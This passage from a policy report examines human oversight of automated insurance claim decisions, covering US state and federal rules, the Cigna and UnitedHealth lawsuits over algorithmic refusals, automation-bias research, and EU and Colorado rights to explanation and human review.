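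In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, issued guidance on how these rules apply to software. Plans may use an algorithm to help decide on cover, but an algorithm that bases the decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's own records does not comply. A prediction of how long someone will need nursing care cannot by itself justify ending cover. Later that year CMS proposed a regulation aimed at AI, but it left this out of the final rule in 2025, so the guidance remains an interpretation of general rules. CMS enforces those rules by fining plans and suspending enrolment, and can ultimately end a plan's contract.

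Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has used little prior authorisation. CMS is testing more of it through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The model is designed to run for six years from January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a short list of services that CMS considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee osteoarthritis. A provider can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient and face a medical review before payment. Technology companies handle the requests with AI and other tools. The design requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to withhold approval.

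On paper, this protects patients as the state acts do, by making a clinician responsible for every refusal. But CMS pays each company a share of the spending it averts, adjusted for quality measures, and the clinicians who refuse care work for that company. Nebraska forbids insurers to pay reviewers by the number of refusals. That arrangement is slightly different, but it raises the same worry that payment may encourage refusals. Arizona, Texas and Washington, three of the six states, have their own laws on who may refuse care, but those laws do not govern traditional Medicare.

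WISeR's approval rates and waiting times would be hard to interpret alone. A company could approve most requests in the end but refuse many the first time, leaving patients to wait while providers resubmit. The share of refused requests that are approved on resubmission, broken down by company and service, is more useful.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

No federal statute has displaced the state acts. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that Congress had yet to pass significant legislation on AI in healthcare as of May 2026. Pressure on the state acts has come mainly from the executive branch. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, and the Commerce Department to evaluate such laws by 11 March 2026. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute, and according to Manatt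 Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), the Commerce Department had not published its evaluation by mid-2026.

The Justice Department has acted in one case. In April 2026 it supported a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's general AI law, arguing that the law's provisions on algorithmic discrimination violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. A federal court suspended enforcement within days, and in May Colorado replaced the law with a much narrower one. The equal protection argument has little bearing on a rule about who signs a refusal. Colorado's governor approved the health insurance act on 2 June, after the state had replaced the general law.

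In June two members of Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would pre-empt state laws on the development of AI models. A law on who may refuse to cover a hip operation concerns the use of a model, so it would probably survive, though the draft could change. The McCarran-Ferguson Act also prevents a federal statute from overriding a state's insurance law unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. The NAIC relies on that framework in opposing pre-emption. Congress could still write a statute that names insurance, and the NAIC's concern about a moratorium suggests that the NAIC doesn't regard the protection as complete.

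ERISA, an older federal law on employee benefits, limits the reach of the state acts for many patients. It exempts health plans that employers fund themselves from most state insurance law. Illinois excluded such plans from its downcoding act.

### The case for a human decision on every refusal

The argument for these laws is that wrongly refusing treatment harms patients, and few of them contest a refusal. Josh Becker, the Californian senator who wrote SB 1120, cited data indicating that insurers nationwide refused more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them, as reported in West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). If almost nobody appeals, the first decision is usually the last, so it should be made with the most care. However, the 49 million presumably includes claims refused for missing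 codes or duplicate bills, which require no medical judgment, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

The objection to having a physician review every request that software would have refused is that the queue grows, which delays care for some patients who are entitled to it. The usual response is to set deadlines. California allows five business days in ordinary cases and 72 hours in urgent ones, and in Nebraska the patient gets the treatment if the insurer is late. These rules protect patients from delay, but they put pressure on reviewers, who must get through the same number of cases by the deadline.

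Legislators also claim that a person can weigh what a model misses. In its declaration, Colorado's legislature listed trauma, culture, grief and hope among the things that AI systems cannot comprehend, and the Office of Senator Josh Becker published the argument that an algorithm does not fully know a patient's history and needs. This claim is the weakest part of the case. A physician at an insurance company rarely meets the patient and works from the same file as the software, so if the records don't mention grief, neither will find it. Physicians also tire, disagree with one another and overlook letters deep in a long file. A current model will read some files more carefully than a hurried doctor.

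The better reply is that a model repeats its mistake in every similar file, which a group of reviewers seldom does. A physician can also telephone the treating doctor, and Nebraska gives that doctor a right to discuss a refusal with the person responsible for it. These are reasons to have a person provide a different kind of check on the model, even if that person is no more accurate on average, but they don't apply if the person simply copies the model.

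That failure is likely when there are many files. If a medical director receives 200 proposed refusals in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each, with no breaks, and the "individual review" required by law is reduced to a signature. Lawson, Wang and Hopkins note in *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation* that a court allowed a suit to proceed in which plaintiffs allege that the insurer Cigna refused claims without proper review. A statute is harder to satisfy this way if it specifies what the reviewer must do as well as who must do it. California's list of things to consider gives an examiner something to look for in the file, and Florida's failed bill would have gone further by requiring an analysis made independently of the software. With an independent analysis, however, the insurer pays for the work twice, and a reviewer who must ignore the software at first can't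 use it to find the relevant page.

The remaining reason to reserve refusals for a qualified person is accountability, since a physician, unlike a company, can lose a medical licence. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) contains a finding that it is not always clear who makes a coverage decision. Its sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, argued that physicians should make the decisions to refuse care because they have taken an oath to do no harm, according to the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026).

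Critics can answer that this puts the blame in the wrong place. The insurer chooses the model, the criteria and the number of files per day, while the physician named on the letter controls almost none of it. A law that only requires a name may let the insurer blame the clinician when something goes wrong. The threat to the physician is also mostly theoretical where the legislature dropped the words on professional conduct, as Arizona's did. Florida's committee replaced the professional's name in letters to policyholders with an identifying number. Still, naming the reviewer is useful even without punishment, because the treating doctor knows whom to call and a supervisor can sort refusals by reviewer and see who signed 400 in a day.

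Of these grounds, the belief that humans have better judgment is the most vulnerable to progress in AI, and a legislature that relied on it alone would have to revisit its law whenever a better model appeared. The argument from harm and accountability is stronger because it supports having a clinician decide refusals even if the software is usually right, provided that the insurer gives the clinician enough time and remains accountable for the process.

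### Why automatic approval stays lawful

Almost none of these laws restrict automatic approval. Colorado expressly allows AI for "expedited approvals", Washington lets plans use it to approve requests under certain conditions, and Iowa allows an algorithm to do the initial review. The reasons follow from the case above. A patient whose request is approved gets treatment sooner and has nothing to appeal, and each automatic approval leaves physicians more time for difficult files. The insurer bears the direct cost of a mistaken approval, so it has its own motive to check the system. Doctors' associations, which promoted several of the bills, do not want to slow approvals.

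Mistaken approvals raise premiums for everyone, and an unnecessary operation can injure the patient, which is CMS's justification for WISeR. But legislators can reasonably leave the cost to the insurer's self-interest and the patient's safety largely to the treating doctor, who recommended the operation and must answer for it.

The approval model also determines which patients wait for a physician, and the insurer sets the model's threshold. If the insurer tightens the threshold so that software approves 50% of requests instead of 80%, the share sent to physicians grows from 20% to 50%, even though software has refused nobody. Arizona's act does not help those patients, because it regulates only refusals. California's and Nebraska's acts also cover delay, so a supervisor there could at least ask why the insurer changed the threshold.

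## What makes a person's review effective

A review is effective when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and does change it when it is wrong. It also helps if the reviewer is independent of the people who built the system and does not suffer for disagreeing with it. A law that allows only physicians to refuse claims does not determine how they review them. One doctor may read the file, telephone the treating surgeon and reject the software's recommendation, while another approves fifty refusals with one click, and the insurer's log could show a name and a time in both cases.

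### What the European texts require

Some of these conditions appear in the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, which the EU's data protection authorities adopted as the Article 29 Working Party in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are not binding, but the same authorities enforce the GDPR. The ICO's British draft contains much the same conditions.

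Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act go into more detail. They do not apply to most claims tools, but they are a useful benchmark because they show what legislators thought oversight needed. Article 14 covers design and applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

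Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An insurer that builds its own model would have the duties of both provider and deployer if the model were high-risk.

Neither article covers how long a reviewer should have, whether the reviewer may work for the team that built the system, or what happens to a reviewer who often disagrees with it. These omissions matter because review time and pressure from managers are central to the two best-known American lawsuits over automated refusals. A supervisor could infer that "support" includes enough time and protection from a manager's displeasure, but neither article states this.

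### Information beyond the system's own output

A reviewer who sees only a recommendation can judge whether it looks plausible, but not whether it is right. That requires the material behind it, such as the photographs for a repair estimate or the medical records for a refused scan. A summary is a poor substitute because the system determines what is left out. Reading everything would remove most of the time saved by automation, so a sensible compromise is to link each statement in the summary to its source page and require the reviewer to open the original documents before any adverse decision.

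Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed off refusals of claims without seeing patient records, according to former employees. The process was called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna listed the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses, and a computer flagged claims where the diagnosis and the procedure did not match. Medical directors, the doctors whom Cigna employs to review claims, then signed off the refusals in batches. Two former Cigna doctors said the flagged claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender. ProPublica investigated the process with The Capitol Forum and published its findings in March 2023, drawing on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

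Cigna called this account incorrect. It said it had created the process to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. PxDx may not be an AI system under the OECD definition, since it uses a fixed list and makes no inferences, but the review would have the same weakness if a far more capable model had produced the recommendations.

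One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor, and the test had confirmed that he was deficient. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier diagnosis of a deficiency, which is what the test was meant to establish. Seven months after the blood sample was taken, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. This single case, chosen by journalists, can't be used to estimate the error rate, but it suggests that access to records is not enough, because the second doctor cited the records and still repeated the mistake.

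### Time

ProPublica's documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total across all the doctors. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in that period, which would have taken her roughly 40 hours at the average speed. An average over batches does not show how long anyone looked at a particular claim, but it does limit the total time the doctors can have spent on them. Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

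Cigna had a financial reason for such quick reviews. Former executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim after the usual review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid for cheap tests. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that this would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, less than an ordinary review could cost, so if the estimates were right, the saving depended on doctors not reviewing the claims properly.

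Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team designed the process, defended it by saying that it identified claims the company was entitled to refuse. He argued that making doctors review each refusal would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. But the Maryland Insurance Administration, a state supervisor, told a reporter who had described the process that medical directors would find it difficult to comply with the state's requirement of objective and flexible evaluation if they were only "rubber-stamping" the software's output. This reply was not the result of an examination.

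### What the court has decided about Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. The main ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage a judge generally takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the claims about the 1.2 seconds and the unopened files remain unproven.

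The insurance plan promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did decide. The judge held that the plan could not be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a breach of California's rule that only a licensed professional may refuse care as unnecessary, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. No insurance supervisor appears to have stated as directly that reviewers need enough time.

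The plaintiffs lost other parts of the case. Three of the six could not challenge the review process because Cigna produced evidence, which they did not rebut, that PxDx had never handled their claims. The judge also dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits but let them amend their complaint, Courthouse News reported. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that it had broken the law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". It had earlier called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

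Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026, and two remain (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Later that month, after Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, the parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to treat the case as a class action (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). The trial was still scheduled for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet ruled on whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims properly.

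### Fifty-four seconds a claim

A reviewer can have far more than 1.2 seconds for each case and still have too little time. Suppose a system makes 2,000 recommendations a day and five reviewers each spend six hours on them. Together they have 5 × 6 × 3,600 = 108,000 seconds, or 54 seconds a case. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer could read about 216 words in that time, which is less than a page, and she must also open the file, decide and record a reason.

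Fifty-four seconds could be enough for a claim with one or two documents and one simple question. In that time, a reviewer can compare a windscreen invoice with the policy and the approved price, or a flight-delay claim with the airline's recorded arrival time. She might also be able to assess a dented door if the photographs are clear and the sum is small. Fifty-four seconds would not be enough for a claim that depends on medical records or a disputed exclusion, or that involves suspected fraud or an injury. Refusals generally need longer than payments because the reviewer has to look for evidence in the customer's favour that the system may have missed.

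An insurer can give reviewers more time per claim by sending them fewer claims. If software pays 1,700 of the 2,000 claims in full and the reviewers see only the 300 that it would refuse or reduce, they have six minutes for each. That would be enough for a lost suitcase and a few receipts, but not for a 140-page income protection file. If every case needed 15 minutes, the same five people could handle only 120 a day, and the insurer would need 84 reviewers to cover all 2,000.

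Some insurers appear to divide reviewers' time unevenly while recording every case as reviewed. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes reviewers who concentrate on the complex recommendations, look over the rest for irregularities and approve the whole batch. Knight was writing for a software vendor that sells an alternative, so the description is more a reason to investigate than evidence of the practice. The approach is reasonable if the insurer is candid about it. But since the ICO's draft does not accept spot checks, a British insurer that works this way should treat the unchecked cases as automated and apply the safeguards.

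No supervisor appears to have set a minimum review time per case, and a reviewer could easily meet one by leaving a file open on the screen. An examiner would learn more by asking for the insurer's own calculation of review time, including the number of cases, the staff hours and the reading each type of claim requires.

### Competence and automation bias

A competent reviewer knows the subject, such as orthopaedics or car repair prices, and where the system tends to go wrong. Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies partly on reviewers being aware of automation bias. The experiments suggest that awareness and expertise both help less than one would hope.

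*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half received sound advice throughout, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors who saw the errors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it measures the harm from bad advice but not whether the chatbot is useful overall. Still, these doctors had more AI training than most claims handlers are likely to get.

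Subject expertise partly protects reviewers against accepting wrong automated suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports on 27 radiologists who read breast scans with an AI system suggesting a category for each. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were correct in 19.8% of cases and the very experienced in 45.5%.

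The design of the review task also affects how well people catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, and paying people for accuracy made no consistent difference. Many claims systems also make agreeing less work, because handlers can accept a figure with one click but have to fill in a form to change it. An insurer could ask for a short reason in both cases, so that agreeing is no longer easier.

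Other studies are more favourable to human review. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands with more than 2,800 participants, including civil servants. People did not follow advice from an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a human expert, so automation bias isn't inevitable. However, a customer would be no better off if the reviewer followed a human expert's wrong advice.

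The best evidence from real work comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated in the same county, compared with 9 points when staff decided. A smaller gap does not prove that each decision was better, but these workers had information from the call and other records,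 and they were free to disagree with the score.

Human review and AI can also work well together when AI is used to direct reviewers' attention. In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of 105,934 women (Hernström et al., 2025), software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists in this group found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading than those using the standard method of two readers for every scan. The result supports giving reviewers fewer, harder cases, but the trial did not include software working alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

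*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g of −0.23, a small effect). The combination tended to gain where people alone outperformed the AI and to lose where the AI outperformed them. This is a problem for oversight rules, because it implies that as claims models improve, an average reviewer is increasingly likely to make the result worse by overruling the model when it is right. However, the average covers many different designs, and most of the studies measured overall accuracy. An insurer may reasonably accept slightly lower overall accuracy if its reviewers catch the rare mistakes that would seriously harm customers.

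None of these studies tested claims handlers. A handler who sees 400 recommendations a day, eight of them wrong, has a harder task than a doctor who gets three bad suggestions out of six, because she would be right 98% of the time if she approved everything. For the same reason, a low override rate is weak evidence of effective review without the planted-error tests described in a later section.

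### Authority and the cost of disagreeing

Authority is the condition the texts state most plainly. The EU guidelines require that the reviewer can change the decision, and Article 14 requires that she can disregard, override or reverse the system's output. A job description can easily grant this authority, but managers can weaken it in practice without changing the description. A handler who may raise any estimate, but needs a supervisor's approval for each increase above €200, will raise fewer estimates than she should. A target for how often staff should agree with the system discourages overrides more openly.

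The plaintiffs in a case against UnitedHealth allege something close to this. They are Medicare Advantage customers who needed post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, or the estates of such customers. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, has a program, nH Predict, that estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar patients. According to the complaint, the insurer used the program in place of doctors and made employees follow its "rigid criteria" under threat of dismissal. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises these allegations without deciding whether they are true.

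The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, and that UnitedHealth therefore knew the tool was inaccurate. Even if the figure is right, it isn't an error rate for all refusals, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

UnitedHealth denies the central claim. It says that medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The 2025 order recorded that the company denied using nH Predict at all, but by 2026 the company was arguing that it had not used the program before July 2019 and did not use it to make coverage determinations.

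In February 2025 the judge held that federal Medicare law displaced most of the claims. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived because the insurer's documents told customers that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the court refused in September 2025.

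The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, shows what a court considers relevant when it asks who really made a decision. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgement, but not the source code or underlying data. It must also produce performance evaluations and pay and discipline records, going back to November 2017, for the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations. The order also covers work on nH Predict by the company's internal AI Review Board and the names of the board's members. The judge expressly left open whether the tool makes coverage determinations. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the company must also identify the staff involved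 in the refusals for a sample of 300 patients from the proposed class.

Most recently, on 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). No court has found that the insurer penalised staff for departing from the program's estimate.

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the same insurer in *Refusal of Recovery*, a report by its majority staff published in October 2024. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for prior authorisation of post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The Minnesota court cited the doubling as a reason to let the plaintiffs see documents on how the company's practices had changed. The figures fit the plaintiffs' account but don't show what caused the rise. The pandemic made 2020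 an unusual year for hospitals and insurers, and a higher refusal rate could also mean that reviewers were catching more unnecessary stays. The report was written by one party's Senate staff and is not a finding by a court or supervisor.

A supervisor can ask for this sort of evidence without a lawsuit. It could ask how the insurer appraises and pays its reviewers, whether managers see how often each reviewer disagrees, and what happened to those who disagreed most. Scorecards like Cigna's would be an obvious place to start. No supervisor is known to have published these as standard questions on AI, though Nebraska's ban on rewarding reviewers by the volume of their refusals comes close.

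### Independence from those who built the system

Independence from the team behind the system has the weakest basis in the texts. Neither Articles 14 and 26 nor the EU guidelines mention it. The ICO's draft excludes the system's designer from acting as reviewer, but mainly because designers have no part in the individual case. Arizona's duty of independent medical judgement concerns independence from the recommendation, not from the team behind it.

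Independence still matters because a claims manager who chose the model, promised savings from it and then reviews its refusals has an interest in finding that it works. A reviewer employed by a supplier has the same interest if the supplier's fee depends on the savings, which is the worry about the WISeR pilot. But developers know best where the model is weak, and complete separation would keep that knowledge from reviewers. The practical arrangement is for developers to tell reviewers about known errors, and for someone outside the project to decide the cases and supervise the reviewers.

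### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that rules of this kind may do more harm than good. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency can answer criticism of a bad model by pointing to the human reviewer, who takes the blame when something goes wrong. Knight cites a June 2026 piece in *The Lancet* arguing that in medicine, too, a human in the loop often provides symbolic reassurance more than real protection.

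Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then review that justification before the agency adopted the algorithm.

A common reply is that oversight fails when the conditions it needs are missing, so those conditions should be supplied. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if she has the power to intervene, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. The child protection studies support this reply, because staff with good information and real discretion did correct the system. The mammography study counts against it, because the most experienced radiologists had discretion and could see the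 scans, yet still missed more than half the errors. Given these mixed results, Green seems right to demand evidence in each setting.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) offer a different defence of human involvement. People in automated processes can correct errors, but they can also give reasons, treat the person affected with dignity and answer for the outcome. They argue that a law should state which of these functions it wants and design the role to fit. A claims handler who is no more accurate than the model may still be worth having if she can explain a refusal to a bereaved claimant. But Green's worry remains if the insurer tells customers that the handler is there to catch mistakes.

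The two lawsuits suggest a further reply, specific to insurance. Cigna's promise of a medical director and UnitedHealth's promise of physicians may well have reassured customers, as Green would predict. Those promises are also why the patients are still in court. The only surviving claims against UnitedHealth rest on them, and the judge in the Cigna case used the promise to reject a review that consisted of pushing a button. A written commitment to human review can legitimise a poor system for years, but it also gives customers and supervisors something specific to enforce. Green's proposal would need some adapting for private insurers, which don't submit their software to a public vote. The nearest equivalent would be a supervisor that asked, before an insurer relied on reviewers to catch the system's errors, for evidence that they can.

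## Explanation, appeal and the right to reach a person

Even attentive reviewers miss some wrong refusals, and the customer is then usually the only person with a reason to look at the decision again. She can ask for an explanation, a correction of wrong data or a review by a person, or she can appeal. The law guarantees less of this than customers might expect, particularly where a handler has signed the refusal.

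### What the insurer has to explain

The strongest right to an explanation in Europe comes from the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) interpreted that right in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet's software rated the customer's credit as too weak. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

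The company therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can tell which of their personal data it used, according to MLex's summary of the judgment, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). It need not publish the algorithm, and a formula would not help most people. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, stresses this last point.

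In a claims department, an explanation of that kind could be short. If software refuses a claim for a delayed flight, the insurer could write that the airline's data shows a delay of 2 hours 50 minutes, that the policy pays from three hours, and that ten more minutes would have changed the outcome. A customer whose photograph of the arrivals board shows a longer delay would then know to send it. She would not know this from a letter that gave only the claim's score of 0.31.

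The ruling covers only solely automated decisions, in the broad sense that SCHUFA gave the term. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) also covers decisions that an AI system only influenced. It says that when a decision materially affects a customer, the insurer should, on request, explain the system's influence in simple, non-technical language. The opinion says it creates no new requirements, and the provisions it cites in that passage mostly concern pre-sale product information, insurers' internal information systems and the choice of distribution channels. A supervisor enforcing this point after a refusal would probably do better to rely on the general duty to treat customers honestly and fairly, or on national claims rules.

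The words "upon the customer's request" weaken the duty in practice. EIOPA expects insurers to tell customers when they are talking to an AI system, but in this passage it does not ask insurers to volunteer that a model scored the file in the back office. Someone who sent in a paper form may never know to ask. If a customer does ask, the insurer could truthfully answer that software summarised the file and a handler made the decision, which explains the system's role but not the refusal.

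The IAIS comes closer to asking for reasons. In its paper, it says insurers should explain the determinative factors in resolving a claim or complaint for high-risk uses. But its sample wording tells the customer only that the timing and nature of the incident "matched patterns requiring additional verification", not which aspect of the timing caused concern or which document would settle the matter. The IAIS accepts that insurers may have to withhold detail about fraud detection, and fraudsters would study anything more specific. An insurer could still ask for the plumber's dated invoice without revealing why the model flagged the claim.

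The annex to the IAIS paper describes a better model from US credit law, which requires a notice giving the person's score, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the score, in order of importance. The IAIS invites supervisors to consider borrowing from this. An explanation of a claims decision also needs to identify the policy term behind it, because that is what the customer has to argue about. Statistical tools such as SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output, can show that the age of a roof counted heavily against a claim, but not that the policy excludes old roofs.

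### Correcting data and reaching a person

Suppose an insurer refuses a claim for a leak because a database lists an earlier leak at the same address, but that leak happened to the previous owner. The customer needs to correct the record, because arguing about the policy would not fix the error. The IAIS says that redress should let consumers update, supplement or correct the data that an AI system uses, whether a third party supplied it or the insurer generated it. It should also let them seek human intervention.

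Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires companies that rely on contract or consent to automate a decision to let the customer obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a national law authorises the automation, that law must provide the safeguards. These protections do not apply if a person took a meaningful part in the decision, so a customer whose handler read the file badly has no right under this article to a review by a second person.

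Such a customer has to rely on the insurer's ordinary complaints procedure, which EIOPA thinks will normally suffice for harm that an AI system causes. This is partly sensible, since a separate AI complaints desk would mostly confuse people. But complaints staff are used to checking whether a colleague followed the procedure, and a handler may have followed it perfectly while accepting a wrong recommendation from the system. An examiner could reasonably ask whether complaints staff can see what the system recommended and whether they can depart from it.

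### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado has gone further than most places in writing a general right of review into law, but very little of it applies to insurance. The governor signed the replacement for the state's 2024 AI act on 14 May 2026, according to the legislature's record of the bill (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

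The Colorado General Assembly's enacted *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated technology that materially influences a "consequential decision", which includes decisions on insurance claims. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the company must describe in plain language the decision and the technology's part in it. It must also explain how to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. The customer can then have factual errors in that data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. This right is narrower than the IAIS's version, which would let a customer challenge information the insurer generated.

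The customer can also ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", to the extent commercially reasonable. Under the act, the reviewer must have authority to change the decision and training for the task, must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand the system's limits and the main factors behind its output. These requirements are close to the conditions for effective review in the previous section, except that they do not include time.

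An insurer counts as complying with the whole of the new act in its insurance business if it is subject to Colorado's separate insurance law on algorithms and outside consumer data. That law deals with unfair discrimination, so it does not fill the gap on appeals. The new act lets the insurance commissioner make rules on notices and disclosures to customers, but that provision contains nothing on human review. Insurers not subject to the separate law owe only the notice after an adverse decision. The act's main duties also exclude organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, including health insurers. A Coloradan whose hospital bill is refused must rely instead on the state's health insurance act, which requires a clinician's approval.

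The rules under the act still give insurers a sign of how a regulator thinks about refusing a review. Colorado adopted them on 19 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A company may weigh the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff, but it must support a refusal with specific evidence. An October draft would also have required notices to give the principal reasons for the outcome and say what information was missing, according to National Law Review's article for employers, *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

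According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), a court order prevents the attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after the court rules on a motion by xAI, which had 28 days from the rules' adoption to file it. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, so people cannot sue under the act. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the campaign group EPIC objects to the lack of a right to sue and to the breadth of the act's exemptions.

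### How many customers appeal, and what the overturn rate means

Few customers use the appeal rights they already have. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused about 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of those refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of those appealed. On HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual health policies, customers appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims that year, and insurers upheld 56% of the appealed refusals.

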